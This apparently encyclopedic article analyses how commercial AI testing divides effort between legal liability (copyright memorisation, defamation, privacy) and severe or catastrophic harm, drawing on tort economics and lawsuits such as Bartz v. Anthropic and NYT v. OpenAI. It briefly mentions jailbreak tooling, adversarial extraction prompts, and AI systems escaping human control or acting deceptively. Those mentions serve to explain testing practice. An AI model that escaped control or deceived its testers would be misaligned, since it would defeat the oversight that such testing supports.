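# Legal liability and severe harm as priorities in commercial AI model testing

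## When a company's legal risk and the public's risk call for different tests

AI model testing means checking how an AI system behaves, before or after its release, to find failures that could hurt people or cost the company money. A test may be a few thousand fixed questions with a score at the end, or it may be red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to military war games and then to computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. In an AI exercise, the testers might start from a list of things the model should not do and try one prompt after another until it does one of them.

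Two kinds of company test AI models. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models. Deployers build products on them or use them in their business, as a bank does with a customer chatbot. Most people meet AI through deployers, as Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). There is no obvious limit to the ways a general-purpose chatbot can go wrong, so neither kind of company can test for everything, and somebody has to decide which failures to look for.

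A company's legal exposure to a type of failure is what it can expect to lose through payments, legal costs and court orders. Liability-driven testing aims mainly to reduce this exposure, for example by checking that a model does not reproduce song lyrics or falsely accuse a real person of a crime. Harm-driven testing aims mainly to reduce the expected damage to people, regardless of who would pay for it. The clearest examples are dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give real help with a catastrophic act or carry one out. Severe harm here means death, serious injury or damage on a comparable scale. Catastrophic harm is the extreme end of severe harm, meaning mass casualties or losses too large for any single company to pay for.

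These definitions depend on motive, which is hard to see from outside. Two companies can run the same thousand prompts, one because its lawyers asked for them and the other because its engineers were worried. CSET makes a related distinction between types of organisation. It says commercial developers may care mainly about product safety, which ranges from false outputs to compliance with rules on banned content, while organisations concerned with national security look for harm to whole societies. But a company can have both concerns, so a useful question is how often they would lead it to different tests.

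### Where the motives agree and where they part

A rough sorting of failures by legal exposure and severity gives four cells:

| | Severe harm likely | Severe harm unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **High legal exposure** | Sexual images of children; encouragement of a suicidal user | Copied passages from a novel; a false accusation against a public figure |
| **Low legal exposure** | Help with a biological weapon; an AI system that escapes human control | A wrong answer to a trivia question; a dull poem |

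In the top left cell, the two motives call for much the same test, and a good deal of actual testing belongs there. Child sexual exploitation is the clearest case. The harm is grave, and the company faces criminal law and public disgust as well as civil suits. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which tests for child abuse content among other harms. CSET suggests that lawmakers might find it politically feasible to hold developers accountable for such material even where broader regulation stalls.

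The Microsoft team has also played distressed users in long conversations with chatbots, including one who has lost a loved one and one who expresses an intent to self-harm. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. Here too, a failure could lead to a death and a lawsuit over it.

Legal risk and public risk call for different tests when one is high and the other is low. A chatbot that recites a chapter of a novel physically injures no one, but copyright claims can be enormous, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors showed. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon could contribute to a great many deaths, yet the developer's legal exposure may be modest. A criminal would carry out the attack, which makes the developer's responsibility harder to prove, and damages that matched the harm would exceed what the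 company is worth.

A risk's place in the table can change with the circumstances. A leaked home address is a nuisance to most people but can endanger the life of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the same model poses much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, so a deployer's table may differ from the developer's. Contracts can also shift legal exposure. A developer that indemnifies its customers against copyright claims promises to pay their legal losses, which adds to its own legal risk without changing the harm.

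### What the company expects to pay

Economists of law have a simple model for this. Suppose a company cares only about money. Its first tests of a given category find the easy failures, and later ones find less and less. The company will then keep testing until the next dollar of testing saves less than a dollar of expected payment, where

expected payment = probability of harm × chance of liability × the smaller of the damages and the company's assets.

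The chance of liability is the chance that, once harm has happened, a court makes this particular company pay for it. The public would want the company to keep testing until the next dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. A company that considers only its expected payment stops too early whenever that payment is smaller than the expected harm.

The last term in the formula comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell's injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases. Once assets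 fall below the possible loss, the injurer weighs care against its assets instead of against *L*. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, Shavell proved that care rises with assets and that an injurer with low enough assets takes no care.

Limited assets can also distort a company's decision about whether to undertake an activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant because it can lose no more than $100 million, and then spend too little on safety. Similarly, limited assets could affect an AI company's decision to train or release a model, as well as how much it tests the model.

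The formula contains two separate discounts. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and they propose distinguishing them. A disappearing defendant escapes liability, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to it, while a judgment-proof defendant loses in court but cannot pay. A catastrophe caused partly by an AI system might well involve both problems.

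Some invented numbers show how much the discounts can matter. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion. It faces a 10% chance of a copyright claim that costs it $1.5 billion, and a 0.1% chance that its model causes a catastrophe with $1 trillion of harm. If the catastrophe happened, there would be a 20% chance that a court would hold the developer liable. The developer can run one test that cuts the copyright risk by a tenth and another that cuts the catastrophe risk by a tenth.

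| Invented example | Copyright claim | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | about $150 million, if damages match the harm | $1 billion |
| Expected payment by the company | $150 million | $20 million |
| Saving to the company from the test | $15 million | $2 million |
| Harm that the test spares others | about $15 million | $100 million |

The company's expected payment for the catastrophe is 0.1% × 20% × $100 billion, or $20 million, a fiftieth of the expected harm. It therefore values the copyright test at seven and a half times the catastrophe test, although the public would gain nearly seven times as much from the catastrophe test. With these numbers, the cap on assets distorts the company's priorities more than the uncertainty of liability does. If the company could pay the whole $1 trillion but still had a one-in-five chance of being held liable, the catastrophe test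 would save it $20 million and would come first. If liability were certain but assets were still capped at $100 billion, the catastrophe test would save it only $10 million, and the company would still value the copyright test more.

The numbers themselves are not reliable, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the public would gain less from the second test than from the first. The assets, at least, are realistic in size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, though victims would have to share it with other creditors.

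In this model, small companies have less incentive to run either test. For a start-up with $5 million in assets and the same two risks, the copyright test saves $50,000 and the catastrophe test $100, so the ratio between them rises from 7.5 to 500. Others would bear most of the loss even from the copyright claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes the point about AI legal services, which early-stage companies with limited funds often provide, and adds that these providers frequently limit their liability by contract as well. A company can therefore be judgment-proof against losses smaller than a catastrophe if they are large relative to its assets.

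The evidence that real companies behave like this comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), cites strong evidence of the effect from environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of bankruptcy and environmental risk in drilling. This is reason to take the idea seriously, but it does not measure the effect on an AI developer.

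The legal rule matters too. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than due care, so proper care lets it escape liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence for this reason. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, replied that the result depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but no money, and that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. AI testing costs a great deal in salaries and computing power, so this reply is hard to dismiss here. Negligence also gives a company a clear target only if it knows what a court would accept as due care, and there is little settled law on testing frontier models.

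Shavell reviewed several remedies, including direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, minimum assets and compulsory liability insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends mandatory insurance for frontier developers on these grounds. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that required insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the insured party is and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer can also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy.

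The model's main weakness is that it leaves out everything except payment. A company that caused a mass-casualty event would also lose its customers and perhaps its licence to operate, and its managers might go to prison. Some companies have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its sale of shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. Many people who work on AI safety also do so because they fear the harm. All of this pushes harm-driven testing above the level the formula predicts, so the formula is best read as a forecast of how much of this testing a company would do under legal pressure alone. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that liability on its own can also produce too much caution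 where a new technology is highly uncertain.

### When one test displaces another

Crowding out means that more testing of one category *causes* less testing of another. The example above contains no crowding out. Copyright appears nowhere in the calculation for catastrophes. If Congress abolished copyright tomorrow, the company would still expect to pay $20 million for a catastrophe and would still test too little for one. That is neglect, and it would exist anyway. (There is one small link. A company that has just paid out $1.5 billion has less left to lose, but in the example this lowers the expected payment only from $20 million to $19.7 million.)

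One test crowds out another only when both need the same limited resource. Suppose a copyright test and a catastrophe test cost $1.5 million each. The copyright test would save the company $15 million and the catastrophe test would save it $2 million, so with enough money and people it will run both. If only one team is free before the release date, the company will run the copyright test and skip the catastrophe test. If the catastrophe test costs $5 million instead, the company will skip it even when other teams are idle, although the test would spare the public $100 million. An outsider sees a copyright test and no catastrophe test in both cases. A second team or a later release date would fix only the first case. Fixing the second would take a change in what the company expects to pay or a rule that makes it test.

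Tests for legal risk and tests for public risk are most likely to compete for staff. CSET notes that testers' time and capacity are limited, and that a company's predictions about its model's effects shape who sits on the red team and what they look for, so some harms can get priority over others. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the growing number of AI products and the wider range of risks made fully manual testing impractical at Microsoft. Time before release is also limited. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between AI companies may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. A tight release date forces a company to choose between tests when both need the same people or the same last weeks with the finished model. Otherwise, different teams can work in parallel.

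Tests for legal risk and tests for severe harm often need different people, so they don't always compete for staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside evaluators by specialty, including SecureBio for biological risks and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive actions by models. A copyright lawyer cannot do a virologist's work, so dismissing the lawyer would not add expertise in biological risks. Money is even less of a constraint for a company that can raise billions. Extra safety work also need not take resources from other safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable models. In that model, additional safety research can use computing power from either of the other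 two. Tests are likely to compete most at a small deployer where one engineer has a few days to test everything.

Sometimes a test that a company pays for out of legal caution also protects against severe harm. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free software framework with sets of prompts, automated attack strategies and tools that score a model's answers. The user supplies the objective, so a method built to get round a model's refusals for one kind of forbidden content takes little effort to try on another. The automated scoring carries over less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but that human experts are needed to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Shared software makes the attacks easier to run but doesn't make up for the shortage of these experts.

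A low level of harm-driven testing proves very little on its own. It may even be sensible, since a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test, as Bullwinkel and colleagues remark. To show that liability-driven testing crowds out harm-driven testing, one would want to see legal exposure rise for some companies but not for comparable others, perhaps through a court ruling, and the exposed companies then cut their harm-driven tests relative to the rest. The next best evidence would be a record of a team that moved from harm-driven to liability-driven testing. A company that never ran the severe-harm test, either before or after the lawsuits, is a case of neglect rather than crowding out.

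### The missing budgets

A yearly budget that separated spending on copyright tests from spending on weapons tests would be the obvious evidence of a company's priorities, but no developer or deployer appears to publish one. CSET mentions understandable reasons for companies not to discuss their testing in general, such as proprietary data and the security risk of revealing how they look for weaknesses.

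The figures that do exist are too coarse to show how testing is divided by type of harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of computing power among three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But safety work includes much besides testing, the figure covers only one week, and computing power excludes the salaries of lawyers and biologists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the computing overhead of monitoring as a whole, also without dividing it by type of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues come closer by splitting each year's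 Microsoft red-team operations into safety and security. However, they count operations, so a two-day exercise counts as much as a two-month one, and their "safety" category combines hate speech with child abuse.

That leaves proxies, most of which measure category coverage, meaning which types of harm a tool, benchmark or report tests for and how much of it is devoted to each. The simplest proxy is the number of categories, but it gives a category added in an afternoon the same weight as one that took a year. The count also depends on how finely the author divides the categories, since "privacy" can be one category or six.

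Counting prompts comes closer to measuring effort, but it tends to understate the effort spent on tests that need experts, many of which are aimed at severe harm. Software can produce a thousand variations on a request for song lyrics at almost no cost, while a study in which specialists judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work may involve a handful of tasks and cost far more.

The length of a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, reflects what the company wants to show. A developer has good reason to describe its weapons tests at length but leave out its copyright tests, since plaintiffs' lawyers will read the card. Often there is no report. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) says that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading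 Chinese companies and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. The companies may have tested the rest in private.

Timing is the most direct proxy for what caused a company to introduce a test. If the test appears a month after a lawsuit, it is reasonable to suspect that the lawsuit prompted it. But the death or leak behind the lawsuit may have alarmed the company's engineers before lawyers were involved, and the date a test is announced is weak evidence of when work on it began.

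## Copyright, defamation and privacy claims, and the testing they prompt

A lawsuit is a good reason to run a test only if the test could have caught what the plaintiffs sued over. Copyright, defamation and privacy claims differ a lot in whether testing could have done so, and the claim behind the largest payment so far had very little to do with model testing.

### The books that Anthropic downloaded

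*Bartz v. Anthropic* began in August 2024, when the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 the company's cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its contractors cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away.

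American law permits copying without the owner's permission if it is fair use. A judge decides this by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Judge Alsup weighed them separately for each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He found that training models on the books and scanning the ones the company had bought were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, all four factors weighed against the pirated library, and the judge declined to count the harm that authors might suffer from a flood of competing works when he assessed training.

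That left the piracy claim for a trial in December 2025. Under American law, the owner of a registered copyright can seek statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss. Alsup had certified a class that covered nearly half a million works, so Anthropic faced theoretical liability of more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about 2% of that maximum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the payment as about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the $750 that courts most often award. Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April.

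Authors and publishers have received only part of the settlement money. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* lists four deposits: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 2026 and a last $450 million by September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, which gave it 30 days to pay the rest. According to the Guild and the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were due to go out in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 per work, or about 70% of the total.

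Testing Claude's outputs would not have prevented any of this, because Anthropic had downloaded the files before it released Claude to the public in March 2023. Keeping them would have infringed the authors' rights even if the company had never trained a model on them. The relevant check is a review of where the data came from, but Anthropic's managers would have learned nothing new from it. Mann knew the books were pirated, and Alsup found that the company preferred stealing books to the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring them lawfully, a phrase he took from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

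Output controls did matter to the case in another way. The authors contended, and Alsup assumed, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. But the authors never alleged that Claude had shown a user an infringing copy, because Anthropic had placed software between the model and the public that filtered prompts and answers. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The filters probably spared Anthropic a second claim. They still matter because the class members gave up their claims about past copying of their books but kept any claims about what Claude produces.

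The invented example of a test that removes a tenth of the risk of a $1.5 billion copyright claim overstates the value of the test. The sum is real, but Anthropic could have avoided paying it only by getting its books elsewhere. Testing outputs reduces what a developer pays on copyright claims only when the output itself infringes.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters, which ChatGPT reproduced largely verbatim when users asked simple questions. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. A tester could have found this failure in an afternoon by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics of popular songs.

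According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the judges held that a model may not store protected lyrics in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or reproduce them for a user. OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer), but the court held that the exception did not apply. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that a memorised lyric remains in the model as a copy and serves no continuing analysis.

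Alsup and the Munich judges thus had a similar view of what models do with texts but reached very different conclusions. In California, an output filter helped keep the memorised books from becoming a separate problem. Under the Munich ruling, a filter could block infringing answers but would still leave an unlawful copy inside the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require a combination of measures, including output filters, licences and retraining of future versions. A developer that takes the ruling seriously has to test the model without its filters as well as the finished product.

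OpenAI appealed the judgment in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case could go from the Munich Higher Regional Court to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judgment concerns only the nine lyrics and that related questions were already before the European court in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

A lawsuit over lyrics has also led to a lasting duty to control outputs in the United States, without a judgment or a payment. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models and investigate failures that the publishers reported. The agreement is a very direct link between a lawsuit and continuing checks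 on a model, although Anthropic already had some guardrails when it signed.

### How to test for memorised text

The simplest test requires a clean copy of each protected work in a chosen set. The tester asks the model for the text outright ("What are the words to this song?") or supplies the opening lines and lets the model continue. Software compares the answer with the original and records the longest run of identical words, or the share of the work the model reproduced. The tester has to set a threshold between a run of six words, which may be a coincidence or a common phrase, and a run of sixty, which almost never is. The result depends on that choice.

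Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can do better. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it reproduces a passage of *n* tokens exactly is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the chance that a model will reproduce a whole passage. If the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%, and at 50% it is less than one in a trillion. A tester can calculate this chance from one pass through the model, without requesting the passage thousands of times. Mondaq reports that in the Munich case, the probabilities for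 the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%. Probabilities that high are very hard to explain unless the model had memorised the words.

Developers can run this second test on their own models before release, but many deployers cannot, because they reach the model through an interface that returns only text or a limited set of probabilities. Those deployers can run only the first test, which measures the model and its filters together. That is often the right measure for a deployer, since its customers see only the filtered answers, but the test would not satisfy a court that regards the stored copy as the infringement.

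Both tests need a list of works, but a model may have been trained on millions of books and articles, and testers cannot prompt it for every passage. They therefore test a sample, or concentrate on famous texts, which tend to appear many times in the training data and which models are more likely to memorise. Finding no copying from a hundred bestsellers is poor evidence that a model will not copy from a local newspaper.

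### What the tests found in New York

*New York Times v. OpenAI* may have produced the largest publicly described set of memorisation tests. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 its case joined about a dozen others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports the results from both sides' experts, though as one side's brief, its choice of figures favours OpenAI.

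| Who tested | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles | None |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | On average 2.3% of each article's content |
| Experts for three of the publishers | More than 250 million prompts, some to models not open to the public | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those |

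The first result is 1.2 copied passages per million conversations. Any one user would rarely see one, but a billion conversations at that rate would contain 1,200. The publishers' experts also searched real conversations and found lower rates, from 0.02 to 1.1 per million, though each expert looked only for their own client's articles. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words, less than a paragraph of a news story.

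The second result rules out copying as a common response to questions about an article, but it doesn't show that such questions leave the rate of copying unchanged. At the rate seen in real conversations, 68,000 answers would contain about 0.08 reproductions on average, so finding none would be unsurprising even if asking about an article made copying several times more likely.

The adversarial tests instead measure how much text a determined person could extract. OpenAI calls these techniques extreme and says that no ordinary user would think of them. A company worried about lawsuits still can't ignore them, because the plaintiff's expert will try them, even though a company worried about real harm to newspapers might reasonably ignore them.

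The publishers and OpenAI also dispute what the tests measured. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it had a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was added would show how well it works but would understate how much the model has memorised. In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content.

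If OpenAI did have such tools, the other side could demand its copyright checks. This gives a developer a reason to avoid testing, or at least to avoid writing down the results. A record of failures that the company knew about and didn't fix could make an infringement look wilful, and wilful infringement can bring damages of $150,000 per work. But a developer with no tests would have had little evidence to set against the publishers' figures.

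The case concerns both the models' outputs and the copying of articles for training. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. If the copying for training was unlawful, OpenAI would be liable even if its models had never reproduced an article. Even at $750 per article, the amount courts most often award, damages would total $8.1 billion, although many of the articles may not qualify for a separate award.

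All the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the main questions without a trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling for the Times could upset the whole industry's business models, while a ruling for the companies could weaken publishers' control of their work. OpenAI notes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the court dismissed some of the claims on 6 August. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers have since filed their reply on fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not yet ruled by 11 November. The litigation has led to a vast amount of testing over nearly three years, but no damages have been awarded.

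### Indemnities that require a test

Deployers face copyright risk mainly through their contracts. In September 2023 Microsoft announced its Customer Copyright Commitment, an indemnity for businesses that pay for its Copilot products. If a third party sues one of these customers for copyright infringement over the output, Microsoft will defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement. Later that year Microsoft extended the commitment to customers who build products on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

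Those customers qualify for the protection only if they adopt a list of safeguards that Microsoft publishes. The 2024 version had three main requirements. First, the customer had to give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright. Second, it had to switch on Microsoft's filters for protected text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions. The filter for computer code could merely flag a match, provided that the customer then complied with the code's licence. Third, the customer had to test its own product's output for other people's content, through red teaming or systematic measurement. It had to deal with any significant continuing reproduction, keep a report of the results and give the report to Microsoft if it made a claim.

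The last condition makes testing a requirement for keeping the indemnity, which works like insurance. For example, a small firm that builds a chatbot for restaurant bookings is unlikely to be sued over song lyrics, and its one engineer might never think to test for them. But if the firm's lawyer reads the contract and notices that the indemnity may be worthless without a report on file, the engineer runs the test. The reason for the test is written in the contract, and such a record is rare in this subject.

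OpenAI requires less of customers than Microsoft does. It introduced its indemnity, called Copyright Shield, in November 2023 for business customers and developers. Its terms have not required a test report, but they have excluded claims where the customer disabled or ignored filters and safety features, had no right to the material it put in, or knew or should have known that the output was infringing. The condition about knowledge may discourage testing slightly, because a customer that finds copied text and does nothing can no longer say it didn't know. Microsoft avoids this problem by requiring customers to test for copied text and fix what they find.

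It is hard to say how much testing time these indemnity terms take away from other risks. A basic copyright test needs a few hundred prompts and some text-comparison software, so a deployer could finish it in days. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has also told customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour of any kind. However, no indemnity depends on a report of that broader test, so a busy engineer has less reason to run it. One required safeguard, the jailbreak filter, also protects against worse harms than copied lyrics, because it obstructs people who want instructions for a weapon.

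### False accusations and the people who sue over them

Defamation claims have cost AI companies far less, as far as is publicly known. The first to reach a judgment in the United States was *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the chatbot invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host who was not involved in the case, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI on several independent grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had soon realised that the accusation was false. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

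In ruling on fault, the judge gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce false outputs and to warn users about them. A company that can show such efforts is in a better position, and tests of factual accuracy are an obvious way to show them. But the court did not ask for any particular test, and the warnings seem to have helped OpenAI as much as the engineering did.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after the AI summary above the search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary, and has put its losses at more than $100 million. No court had ruled on the substance of the claim by the end of 2025.

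The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The parties rarely publish the terms of such settlements, and Meta did not say whether it had paid him. In October 2025 Starbuck filed a similar suit against Google, for at least $15 million, over false claims that included accusations of sexual assault. At the end of 2025 that suit was undecided, and no American court was known to have ordered an AI developer to pay damages for defamation by a chatbot.

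To test for defamation, a tester asks the model about real people and companies, with and without leading questions, and checks every damaging statement in the answers against reliable records. This is much harder to do well than testing for song lyrics. There is no original text to compare with, so a person or a second model has to judge each statement. The people most at risk are also often obscure, which means that there are few records to check and that testers are unlikely to pick the right names. No sensible sample would have included both Mark Walters and a solar installer in Minnesota.

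Companies can instead wait for complaints and then block the particular error. OpenAI appears to have done something like this. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Blocking a name protects the company from a repeat claim by that person, but not from claims by other people.

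### Privacy fines

In Europe, pressure over privacy has come mainly from regulators. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, the largest fine on a chatbot developer that was widely known by 2025. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about it, failed to report a March 2023 data leak and lacked a system to check users' ages. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

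In spring 2025, the same authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, again over its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of effective age checks.

Testing the model's outputs would have prevented almost none of these violations. The legal basis for using data is a matter for lawyers and record-keepers, and age checks are a product feature. The leak, which let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, came from a fault in ordinary software, and conventional security testing is the way to find such faults.

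Output tests suit complaints like the one that the campaign group noyb filed in Norway in March 2025. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his children, mixed with true details such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Noyb argued that this broke the rule in European data protection law that personal data must be accurate. In the United States the same answer would look like grounds for a defamation claim, so a single set of prompts about private individuals could test for both problems. Testers can also adapt the methods for memorised text to check whether a model will output a stranger's telephone number or address. Of the privacy tests, this one has the strongest case for preventing serious harm, because revealing an address can endanger someone in hiding.

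### Payouts and fears

| | Copyright | Defamation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest known payment** | $1.5 billion, by Anthropic | No court award known by the end of 2025; settlement terms mostly secret | €15 million fine on OpenAI, reportedly annulled |
| **Typical outcome** | Long litigation, then settlement or appeal | Judgment for the company or a private settlement | Fine or order by a regulator, then an appeal |
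| **Matching test** | Memorised text in outputs, but a review of data sources for the largest payment | Questions about real people, with answers checked against records | Extraction of personal data, but legal and product checks for most fines |

Companies test outputs for copyright, defamation and privacy problems more than their payments so far would suggest. The one very large payment was over how a company obtained its data, and court rulings against outputs have so far brought an injunction and a claim to damages over nine songs. Companies nevertheless adopted output controls early. Anthropic filtered Claude's answers before authors sued it, and Microsoft made copyright testing a condition of its indemnity almost two years before Anthropic settled. AILuminate, an industry benchmark, has separate categories for defamation, privacy and intellectual property, although the known costs of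 defamation and privacy claims are at most a hundredth of those of copyright claims.

Fear of future claims explains this timing better than past payouts do. Testing on that basis is reasonable, since legal exposure concerns future losses. But the maximum damages per work, multiplied by half a million works, came to fifty times Anthropic's final bill. A legal department that plans around the maximum will ask for more copyright testing than the likely payments justify.

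Companies may also have motives other than fear of lawsuits. Customers dislike a writing assistant that plagiarises and a search engine that defames them, so a company would want to fix both faults even if nobody could sue. The Microsoft condition is the clearest exception, because it requires a test report to be ready for a legal claim.

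## AILuminate, an industry benchmark with twelve hazard categories

AILuminate is a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, with a fixed collection of prompts and a common method of scoring the answers. It covers both legal and severe harms, so it shows how a large part of the AI industry divided a test between the two kinds of harm when many companies had to agree on one list. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI systems, released version 1.0 in December 2024 in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore.

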